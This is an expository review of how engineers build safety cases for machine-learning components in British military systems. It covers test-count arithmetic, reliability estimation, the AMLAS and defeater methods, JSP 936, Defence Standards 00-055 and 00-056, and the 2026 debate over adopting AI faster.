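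Engineers should therefore not count a person as an independent channel without checking whether the same conditions could make both the person and the system fail. Low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also dazzle the driver. Adelard recommends that operators know the task well enough to do it themselves, and that designers reduce a system's autonomy if people could not otherwise control it adequately. For a vehicle that has to react faster than a person can, that could mean slowing it down enough for the supervisor to act.

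## How much confidence is needed, and how a safety case shows it

A monitor or a second channel reduces a learned component's contribution to the risk, so developers need less confidence in the component. Under Principle 4+1, confidence that the other four principles hold must match the software's contribution to the risk. According to Dstl, engineers need a way to generate confidence and a way to describe how much they have. For ordinary software, they use assurance levels for both.

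### Levels of rigour for ordinary software

An *assurance level* is a grade that sets how rigorously developers must build and check software, based on the harm its failure could cause. Engineers work out the worst credible effect of a failure, assign the matching level, and carry out the activities the standard lists for it. In civil aviation, the levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people independent of the development team must check more of the work.

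Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, ask what such levels prove. They also discuss IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, which has four *safety integrity levels*. Each level covers a range of failure rates, measured per hour for systems that work continuously and per demand for systems that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system. A shutdown system at level 4, the highest, must fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

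Engineers can seldom measure such low rates for software before it enters service. They can collect statistics on many copies of a hardware part, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. The standards therefore require a process instead of a measurement. Developers who follow the steps for level 4 may claim enough confidence for level 4, even though nobody has measured the failure rate. DO-178B, the aviation standard at the time, stated that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

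Habli and colleagues point out that this swaps one kind of uncertainty for another, because a failure rate describes chance and confidence describes how much people know. A team can be certain that it followed every step and still have little idea how often the software will fail. They also cite a 2001 assessment by McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that more rigorous steps lead to fewer failures, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. They want developers to argue from the product instead, by explaining why particular test results or proofs show that the software performs each safety function.

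### Whether machine learning has such a scale

In their 2019 paper on the Frazer-Nash project, McCloskey and colleagues noted that learned software had no assurance levels of its own. The older scales were based on decades of experience with ordinary software, and engineers had no comparable experience with learned components in safety-critical roles. Some of the activities they prescribe, such as measuring structural coverage, also reveal very little about a trained network.

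Engineers can still assign a level on the old scale to a learned component, as in the Federal Aviation Administration's study of a runway alignment system at level A. But developers have no agreed list of what they must do at each level.

No such list appears to have won general acceptance by December 2026. In aviation, EUROCAE is writing guidelines with SAE International, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Adelard's report for ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes ISO/IEC 5469 in its overview of international standards. This 2024 document on functional safety and AI sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. The classes may help engineers decide whether to use a technology, but they do not specify how much evidence a given network needs for a given risk. Engineers still have to argue that case by case, as McCloskey and colleagues recommended.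 The most direct argument rests on a long run of tests without a failure.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a component fails with probability p each time the system uses it, and that the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this number is very small and the component passes all n tests anyway, its true failure probability is probably lower than p. To claim this with confidence C, engineers need

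(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, n is 29,956. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent increases n to about 46,000. When p is small, n is close to 3/p at 95 per cent confidence.

The table applies the formula to the upper limits of the four levels in IEC 61508, at 95 per cent confidence.

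| Level | Failures per demand, below | Tests needed without a failure | Failures per hour, below | Running time needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Testing can realistically support claims about failures per demand, but not most claims about failures per hour. The most critical aircraft software must fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times per flying hour. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would take 340 years. Habli and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli's well-known estimate of 114,155 years, but that is 1 billion hours, which would give only 63 per cent confidence even without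 a failure. According to Habli and colleagues, testing before release can in practice demonstrate failure rates of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour.

That is enough for some learned components, provided the rest of the system protects against their mistakes. Pai's taxiway warning, for example, would need about 15,000 taxi operations without a failure to confirm a sign, which is a large but not unreasonable number.

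If engineers allow for one failure in the whole run, they need about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. If they correct the fault that caused the failure, they have a new component and must start counting again.

The tests also have to be independent, and successive pictures of the same sign are not. A car's camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 30,000 pictures in 17 minutes, but they might show only a few dozen signs.

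### Retraining and changes in use

A retrained network has different weights, so the earlier tests were of a different program. How much they still show depends on how much its behaviour has changed. Let d be the proportion of inputs in service on which the old and new versions give different answers. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only on those inputs, so its failure probability is at most

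p + d

To keep the total close to 1 in 10,000, engineers would have to show that d is tiny too. Showing that the versions disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs takes another 30,000 comparisons with no disagreements. A computer can make these comparisons on unlabelled pictures, which saves a great deal of work, but retraining a network is of little use if its outputs never change.

Running the whole test again on the same pictures is not a complete answer either. Suppose a team tries 20 unsuitable models, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

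1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The team would then release the lucky model with what looked like 95 per cent confidence. Testing each attempt on fresh data avoids this problem, but the team needs more data each time.

Sometimes another company retrains the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on a language model that its supplier can change without notice. A safety case usually assumes that the approved version stays the same, and the system's owner may not know when a supplier's change has broken that assumption.

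Confidence can also fall even when the software stays the same. The probability p applies only if the tests follow the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Results from one region may not hold in another, as with the road-sign model that was exposed to more heavy rain. In war, an enemy can change the profile on purpose. If the enemy learns that a detector performs poorly against one kind of camouflage, they will use more of it.

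### From a hazard to an estimated failure probability

Dong, Huang and colleagues build the operational profile into their estimate in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, which Dstl helped to fund. Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects structures such as pipelines and then docks itself. One hazard is that it comes too close to a structure. A HAZOP shows that this could happen if the network misclassifies an object, so that the planning software receives the wrong information and the vehicle steers badly. The engineers write this chain of events as one path through a fault tree, then divide the acceptable probability of the hazard among the events at the bottom of the tree.

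Suppose, with invented figures, that human divers get too close on 1 inspection in 1,000 and that the vehicle has to do as well. If engineers give misclassification a quarter of this budget, and the vehicle meets five structures on each inspection, then the network may misclassify at most

(1/1,000) × (1/4) × (1/5) = 1 structure in 20,000

They could relax this limit if another part of the vehicle, such as its sonar, would catch many of the mistakes. Dong and colleagues suggest the performance of divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but found too little data on it. The case study therefore has no numerical safety target, and they urge the industry to start collecting the data.

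Their method for estimating how often the network fails begins by dividing all possible inputs into small cells. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong, then

P(misclassification) = Σ wᵢ λᵢ

Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that labels points in a square with sides of length 1. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. Each cell should then contain points with only one label. They estimate the weights w by fitting a smooth surface to the collected points, so that crowded areas count for more. To estimate λ, they test the network on random points in each cell and count the wrong answers. If a cell contains points with different labels, they cautiously assume that the network is always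 wrong there.

The network got 1.80 per cent of its test points wrong, but the method gives a failure probability of 0.49 per cent. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.30 per cent. The weights raise the estimate because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

The estimate may be too optimistic. Many cells contain no labelled points, and for these Dong and colleagues treat the network's most frequent answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs badly across whole regions, and suggest that people could label some of these cells. Their upper bound of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent, accounts for sampling error but not for the risk that such assumptions are wrong.

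Pictures have too many possible values to divide up in this way. Dong and colleagues instead compress each picture into a short list of numbers (8 for the underwater vehicle) and use these to estimate how common that kind of picture is. They add random noise to a sample of pictures and measure how often the network's answer becomes wrong. The table shows the results for two standard collections, with ordinary training and with *adversarial training*, in which developers train the network on pictures altered to mislead it.

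| Pictures | Training | Error on test pictures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Animals and vehicles | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the animals and vehicles, the two measures rank the networks differently. The ordinarily trained network does well on clean pictures but badly on the noisy ones in this test, where each brightness value can change by up to a tenth of the full range. If a real camera produced noise like that, the adversarially trained network would be the better choice, but with a noise-free camera the ordinary one might be. An engineer therefore has to justify the assumed noise before using the estimate in a safety case.

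The estimates for the digits are surprisingly low compared with the test errors. One likely reason is that the sample was as large as the whole collection of 70,000 pictures, 60,000 of which the network had seen in training. If the sample included those pictures, the results are weaker evidence of how the network would perform on new ones.

For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability, but the detector's average precision over six kinds of object fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and location errors. On a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, it fell further, from 0.99 to 0.80, and was 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that training a network to resist noise can make it less reliable if accuracy falls this much.

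Their estimate covers only classification. A vehicle also has to locate an object accurately, detect it in time and keep track of it, which Dong and colleagues leave to future work. To make independence more plausible, they count only the picture in which each object first appears. The method is most useful for showing which assumptions a reliability claim depends on. A regulator would still have to check those assumptions before accepting the figure it gives.

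### Combining different kinds of evidence

Neither the prescribed process nor the number of tests is likely to give enough confidence in a learned component. Developers of ordinary software can face a similar gap in evidence, for example when they buy a product whose maker kept few records of how it was written. In *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, a 2020 thesis sponsored by Dstl, Standish argues that accepting only process evidence rules out some technical solutions. The alternative is *diverse evidence*, a range of independent evidence that together gives enough confidence. It might include test results, a product's service history, models of its reliability and the competence of the people who made it.

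Standish studied how courts, doctors and government policymakers judge evidence, then built a tool to help engineers judge it. Users rate the characteristics of each piece of evidence, and the tool combines their ratings using fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with imprecise judgements such as "fairly strong". It also accounts for cost and time, and searches for efficient combinations of evidence. After trying the tool on several defence case studies, Standish concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. Because this equivalence is in compliance rather than measured failure rates, the doubts about whether a better process produces safer software also apply here.

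Extra evidence adds much less if it shares a weakness with the evidence engineers already have. Suppose they think a network is as likely to meet its requirement as not, and then get a good test result that is ten times as likely if the network meets the requirement as if it doesn't. The odds that it meets the requirement become 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent. A second, equally strong and independent result raises the odds to 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. But if both tests used the same unrepresentative pictures, the second result may add almost nothing.

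This is a real danger with learned components. An accuracy figure, a proof of local robustness and an estimate like Dong and colleagues' may all depend on the same set of pictures, although they look like different kinds of evidence. Even a much smaller trial in a real vehicle would add more.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case needs an explanation of why the evidence supports the conclusion, as well as the evidence itself. In 2021 Adelard produced templates for Dstl to help with this. They cover writing requirements, hazard analysis, a system of monitors, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

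The templates have three basic parts. A *claim* is a statement about the system, such as "the detector is safe enough". *Evidence* is a fact that supports a claim, and an *argument* explains why it does. Since no single test can show that a detector is safe enough, engineers replace the vague claim with a more precise one, such as that the detector meets a list of requirements. This step needs a *side claim* that the requirements are clear, complete and valid, because otherwise engineers could prove that the detector meets every requirement on a list that leaves out stop signs.

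Some templates, such as a legal template for a will, only need their details filled in. Bloomfield and colleagues think autonomous systems are too new for that, so they offer their templates as scaffolding and discuss how to adapt each one. They also tried to find faults in the templates at two workshops, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

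### One branch of an argument, from a missed stop sign to test results

York's AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, ties the argument more closely to the work of building a model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. AMLAS has six stages, each with an argument pattern that developers complete with their own claims and evidence. The table follows one branch of the argument for the detector of British road signs.

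| Stage | What developers have to show | Evidence for the stop-sign branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements come from the hazards of the whole car | An analysis showing that a missed stop sign could cause a collision, and that the detector must find the sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | The targets for the model preserve the intent of the safety requirements | A review or simulation that supports an average precision of at least 0.90 across the expected weather, light and damage to signs |
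| 3. Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks on the images and labels, and a log of how developers obtained them |
| 4. Learning | Developers chose and trained the model appropriately | A log of their decisions, and results on an internal test set |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its targets on data that its developers have not used | Independent test results, and an analysis of how much fog the model can tolerate |
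| 6. Deployment | The model still meets the safety requirements inside the car | The same tests repeated on the car's own computer, and a plan for monitoring in service |

The figures are illustrative, but Paterson and colleagues explain where such numbers should come from. Engineers might start with the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver misses in 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the total number of stop signs along those miles gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. From this they can work out how many frames the detector must get right, and from what distance, much as Pai did for the taxiway signs.

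Another requirement limits false detections of stop signs to less than 1 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, a detector just within that limit could still report a non-existent sign about once every three seconds. The argument therefore depends heavily on the software that determines when to accept the detector's output, and that software also needs a safety case.

A single piece of evidence can involve a lot of work, as the fog analysis shows. In the example, developers add increasing amounts of simulated fog and find that average precision drops below 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5. They can then argue that the model is robust enough if real fog stays below that level. But 0.5 is a setting in a mathematical model of fog, so somebody also has to work out how far a driver could see at that setting.

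There is a gap between stages 1 and 2, because a detector can meet the target for the model without meeting the requirement to find the sign in 95 per cent of frames. For example, a detector that finds the sign in 90 per cent of frames, never reports a false one, and cannot find the sign in the other frames at any setting has an average precision of 0.90, which meets the target but not the requirement. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the target satisfies all the safety requirements, but in their example they explain how to do this only for the sign's location.

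Paterson and colleagues want the verification data in stage 5 to contain more difficult cases than the car would normally meet, to expose weaknesses. Such data does not follow the operational profile, so the error rate on it does not estimate the failure rate in service, and the formula does not apply even if the system passes 30,000 of these tests. Developers who want both to expose weaknesses and to estimate the failure rate need two sets of data.

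Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to one that recommends sepsis treatment. One of the hardest parts of the sepsis project was defining an unsafe treatment, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to do together. Paterson and colleagues still consider some basic questions open, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the criteria for data. They designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so it does not directly cover large language models.

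### Recording the reasons for doubt

A team could fill in every box of the stop-sign argument without noticing the gap between 0.90 and 95 per cent. The finished diagram would look the same as one with a sound argument, and a busy reviewer might check only that each claim had a document attached. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, but they argue that explicit patterns reduce this danger because they capture good practice and mark where developers must supply details of their own system. These marks can help a reviewer find missing details, but they don't reveal whether the details a team has supplied are weak.

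Bloomfield and colleagues address this with *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed a stop sign. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a suspicion that the test pictures were too easy. Engineers add the defeaters to the safety case and try to answer them with new evidence or by changing the claim. They can also find defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

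The confidence that remains after engineers have answered the defeaters is hard to quantify, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe its calculation as a research topic. Instead of calculating it, engineers often work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters. That judgement can be wrong or biased, so reviewers need to know how the engineers reached it.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that teams often record defeaters inconsistently or leave out the reasoning. They warn that this makes it possible to game an audit and give a false impression of confidence. After reviewing 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for a good record and designed a standard card to meet them. The card records the doubt, who raised it and when, where in the system it applies, why it matters and how the team has dealt with it.

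For the stop sign, a card might record that a detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still miss the sign in 10 per cent of frames. It would also list the reviewer who noticed this, the version of the requirements they read and their experience with detectors. The doubt matters because the car could drive into a junction without stopping. The remedy is to test directly whether the detector finds the sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, and to repeat the test after every retraining. If the team rejected the doubt instead, it would have to give its reasons, and a later reviewer could disagree.

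This is a good answer to the worry about templates, but the evidence for it is limited. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies of their own but not yet with other users, so nobody knows whether the cards help reviewers find more faults. A team could also fill its cards with easy doubts and leave out the awkward ones. Reviewers from outside the team would make that harder, especially if they wrote some of the cards.

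Some doubts arise only once a system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, whose developers had followed AMLAS. In use, the system sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had listed this as a hazard during design, so the developers had to return to the hazard analysis that began the safety case.

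## What military rules now require

A British military safety case has to convince the officials and officers who will answer for the consequences if it is wrong. Their main rules on AI are in the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Defence Standards 00-056, on the safety of whole systems, and 00-055, on software and programmable chips, also apply. The regulator for military flying has issued its own advice on AI.

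To see how these rules fit together, suppose a company wants to sell the ministry Banks and Ashmore's fictional uncrewed aircraft, which uses a neural network to detect when it has landed.

### Who judges the evidence

JSP 936 defines AI broadly enough to cover the landing detector, software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, planning tools, and even a large language model that helps with personnel work. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot if little depends on what they produce. One reason to include language models is that their mistakes can be hard to notice. A commander may act on a plausible but false summary and never find out, whereas everyone will know if the landing detector cuts the engine too early.

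The company's own duties come mostly from standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). The company must identify every hazard with a credible cause, including attacks through computer networks and harm from functions that are working normally. The car that Smith and colleagues describe, which followed an old lane marking into the next lane, is an example of the last kind. The company can choose its methods of analysis but must justify them.

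Only an *accountable person* can declare an aircraft safe enough. That person must judge that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. One accountable person in the ministry is responsible for buying the aircraft. Another is responsible for operating it and may need a separate safety case if the unit will use it differently.

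Under JSP 936, too, the owner of the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate. Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the risk owner must know enough about its errors, weaknesses and intended operating conditions to understand the risk. This is fairly easy if the company trained the landing detector itself, but much harder for a commercial language model whose supplier keeps the details secret.

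A second chain of officials handles ethical risk, which in the directive includes reliability. Each of the Ministry of Defence's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), all have nominated one. An organisation can handle minor risks itself, but a project rated critical goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

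The approval level depends on *residual risk*, the risk that remains if every protection works as intended. That assumption is optimistic for a learned component. In Dario and colleagues' tests, the best single monitor caught only a fifth of a runway detector's errors, so a project that assumed its monitor would work could get approval at too low a level.

### The five principles inside the defence standards

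The "four plus one" principles had official standing in British defence several years before Lennon and Ashmore proposed extending them. *Safety Management Guidance for Software Only Projects* (2014), a leaflet from the ministry's equipment-buying organisation, DE&S, quotes them from an earlier issue of standard 00-056. The wording is almost identical to the version Hawkins and colleagues published in 2013. The main change is that "programmable element", which also covers custom chips, replaces "software". Lennon and Ashmore were therefore asking whether neural networks could meet principles that the ministry already applied to its suppliers.

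The principles now appear as objectives in standard 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). A code of practice for munitions, the Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), lists six of them. Five are the familiar principles with small changes, and the fourth now mentions hazardous behaviour that comes from generating or using data. The sixth concerns adaptive behaviour and may or may not be the principle that Lennon and Ashmore added in 2017.

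The table sets these objectives beside what JSP 936 asks of a learned component.

| Objective in standard 00-055 | What JSP 936 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Requirements address the hazards | A hazard analysis that includes failures in the data, with any new hazards passed up to the system level | How to turn a hazard into a limit on the model's errors |
| 2: Detailed requirements preserve the intent | Proof that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement | What would count as proof |
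| 3: The supplier shows that the requirements are satisfied | Tests across the operating conditions, including their boundaries and realistic rare cases | How many tests are enough |
| 4: The supplier finds and mitigates hazardous behaviour | An analysis of failures, limits on what the system can do, and safe behaviour outside the operating conditions | How to find the inputs that nobody foresaw |
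| 5: Confidence matches the risk | Confidence in proportion to the reliance that people place on the system | Any scale for measuring it |
| 6: The supplier deals with adaptive behaviour | Procedures that keep the evidence valid when the AI changes | How much to repeat after each change |

The second row contains the biggest departure from earlier practice. The ministry accepts that machine learning developers often lose traceability between requirements and implementation at the level of low-level requirements. It therefore allows the training algorithm and the requirements on the data to take the place of low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore proposed something similar in 2019, although they treated the data itself as the detailed specification. For the landing detector, the company might require recordings of gentle touchdowns in the wet and choose a loss function that heavily penalises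 early detection. It would then have to explain why these choices together keep the engine running until the aircraft is on the ground.

Standard 00-055 is harder to apply. Before they sign a contract, the company and the ministry are supposed to agree which published standard will govern development and how much safety evidence the company will supply. According to the munitions code, people overlook these two requirements more often than any others. The ministry has ready-made instructions for three standards: IEC 61508 for industrial systems, DO-178 for aircraft software and DO-254 for aircraft electronics. None of the three was written for trained networks. The company may propose another standard, but independent specialists should first check it against the ministry's criteria.

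The munitions code calls a rigorous development process "the only viable method" of reducing hazards from programming errors, because testing can't cover every combination of inputs. It does not mention machine learning, where such a process reduces hazards less effectively.

### Data and testing under JSP 936

The ministry wants data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, criteria it takes from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Developers must keep separate sets of data for training, their own tests and verification by another team. They must also record where all the data came from, partly to guard against data poisoning. The directive advises care with synthetic data because a network may respond to features that a person would not notice.

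Balanced data can distort the estimate of a failure rate. The ministry suggests that rare situations may need more than their natural share of the examples, so that the network learns to handle them. Suppose that 1 landing in 100 is on snow, but the developers make snow 20 per cent of their recordings. When they split one collection into three sets, each set should have the same characteristics as the whole, so the verification data will also be 20 per cent snow. If the network fails on 5 per cent of snow landings and 0.1 per cent of others, the verification team will measure a failure rate of

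0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.1% = 1.08%

In service the rate would be

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%

The test overstates the rate by a factor of about seven. It would understate the rate if the network did better on the extra examples than on ordinary ones. The directive recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. Engineers could then keep snow at its natural share of that data.

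After retraining, developers must test the old behaviour as well as the new. In service, operators must monitor both the surroundings and the network's performance. Checking performance is straightforward for the landing detector, because the flight recording will show afterwards when the aircraft touched down. It may be close to impossible for software that looks for vehicles in surveillance pictures, because nobody may ever learn which vehicles it missed.

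The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It puts evidence that the testing was sufficient under "should", although this is one of the hardest things to show for a learned component. The ministry's examples of such evidence include structural coverage of the model, which is difficult to defend because Harel-Canada and colleagues found almost no evidence that higher neuron coverage exposes more errors. Coverage of the operating conditions, another of the ministry's examples, would give the risk owner more information.

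Where AI replaces a person or an older system, engineers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. They then don't have to invent a risk target, but they do have to know how well the predecessor performed. Dong and colleagues looked for performance figures for human divers and found too few to use.

Under the directive, AI "must not be adopted" if the requirements are too vague or the behaviour too unpredictable for anyone to assure the system adequately. The directive sets no threshold for applying this rule. Projects may also depart from requirements they can't meet, as long as they assess and manage the extra risk, and a covering note describes much of the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". A confident team may therefore plan to fix a shortfall later when a more cautious team would treat it as a reason to stop. The ministry undertook to review the directive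 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### Military aircraft

In February 2024 the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, still expected special standards for AI. Its two-page notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), promised them "in due course" and told companies to follow the existing principles until then. It also described AI as inherently non-deterministic, which is wrong for a network whose weights are fixed.

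The Military Aviation Authority's next notice, MAA/RN/2025/04 of October 2025, contains no such promise. It refers companies to outside guidance, including York's AMLAS method and material from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. It also drops the remark about non-determinism and recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. It prescribes no way of resolving the differences from ordinary software "without architectural mitigation".

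This favours designs in which developers train the network on a large, high-quality set of labelled examples, freeze it, and use it only in defined operating conditions. They build a safety monitor around it using traditional methods. For the landing detector, the monitor might block engine shutdown above a certain airspeed, whatever the network's output.

The authority's notice is guidance and does not forbid other designs, so a company could seek approval for a network without a monitor. But the company would have no agreed method to follow, and it could not rely on testing alone. The authority considers it infeasible to test AI in all foreseeable conditions, and says such testing is no substitute for sound development. Networks that keep learning in flight come closest to being ruled out, because the authority expects them to bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers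 know better how to assure them.

The route to approval depends on whether the aircraft is certified. For a certified aircraft, the company should raise a formal review item to agree with the authority how to assure the AI. For uncertified uncrewed aircraft, the level of scrutiny depends on the danger to people, so the landing detector would get less scrutiny on a small aircraft over an empty range than on a large one over a town. If evidence is missing, the operator may need to restrict flights or fit manual overrides and "kill" switches. For all aircraft, the safety case should also state how uncertain its risk estimates are.

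The authority's advice offers a practical way to assure components such as the landing detector, whose dangerous outputs a conventional monitor can recognise. It does little for many camera-based tasks.

### The United States and civil aviation

American military engineers use a system safety standard called MIL-STD-882. Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has an annex on adopting the 2012 issue, MIL-STD-882E. This issue grades software by how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has over the hazard. Grade 1 requires the most work, and grade 5 requires no safety-specific work.

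| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no chance for anything else to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that something else must complete, or has independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information that people use in decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
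| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At grade 1, engineers must test in depth and analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, though code analysis is of little use for a trained network. At grade 4, safety-specific testing is enough, and a learned component can be tested this way like any other. American designers therefore have the same incentive as British ones to give a network less control. But if the accident would be catastrophic, the software stays at grade 1 even when a monitor or other safeguard has time to intervene.

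The standard is older than most uses of neural networks in vehicles, and American writers have proposed ways to fill the gap. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence around explicit claims, much as Adelard's templates do, and updating it after the system enters service. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that buyers need evidence about changing conditions and continued monitoring, as well as accuracy on a fixed test. JSP 936 already requires much of this. A British buyer still could not rely on an American assessment alone, because a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy.

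Civil aviation may eventually provide the missing development standard. EUROCAE and SAE International are due to publish a joint document, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, at the end of December 2026. The Military Aviation Authority already suggests that companies take this work into account. Publication alone would not make the new standard acceptable for a British military project, because it is not one of the three the ministry has already adopted under 00-055.

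Companies can meanwhile use the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2020), voluntary guidance that people from Dstl helped to write. Its objectives describe outcomes at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. One objective is "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately". This wording lets a team choose its own methods, but two assessors could easily disagree about what is appropriate.

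In a later edition, the SCSC matched the objectives to AMLAS and added material on reinforcement learning. It also reworded one objective to read "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." For the landing detector, that might mean keeping the engine running when the four readings are unlike any in the recordings. Nobody has to follow the SCSC's objectives, but the Military Aviation Authority lists them among the guidance to consider, so a company that ignored them might have to explain why.

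### The dispute over speed and oversight in 2026

On 10 June 2026 the defence secretary and the ministry's most senior officials and officers wrote to everyone in defence, saying that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They described a new taskforce whose work includes swarms of uncrewed systems, and asked staff to "be bold". They also said they would explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

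Others doubted that the ministry could yet apply its existing rules. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of JSP 936 in a report published the same month. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary, says they found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and skills. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, accepts that recent reforms have made buying faster but doubts that they deal with what is distinctive about AI. It recommends redesigned contracts and a market of trusted assurance companies.

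That autumn an opinion article in War on the Rocks (2026) called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. It warned that investing rapidly without these safeguards could undermine the security that the investment is meant to provide, but conceded that safeguards might put a military at a disadvantage against opponents who have none.

JSP 936 already makes testing mandatory on paper, since it says that projects "must" verify their AI across its operating conditions. The critics have a stronger case about who checks compliance. Each organisation reports on its AI once a year to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, so the ministry is still checking itself, and outsiders have little way of seeing how often projects depart from the requirements.

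According to War on the Rocks, Britain's access to the leading American models for testing depends on trust and goodwill. A risk owner who can't find out a model's known weaknesses can't meet the directive's condition for reusing it.

The June letter predates the War on the Rocks article, so it is a statement of the ministry's position, not a reply to the article. A fast evaluation service would be useful, especially for rejecting poor models early. But a model that does well in a general evaluation may still fail in the specific use its safety case must cover, for example when the lens is muddy. A faster service also does not reduce the number of tests needed to support a claim about the model's failure rate.
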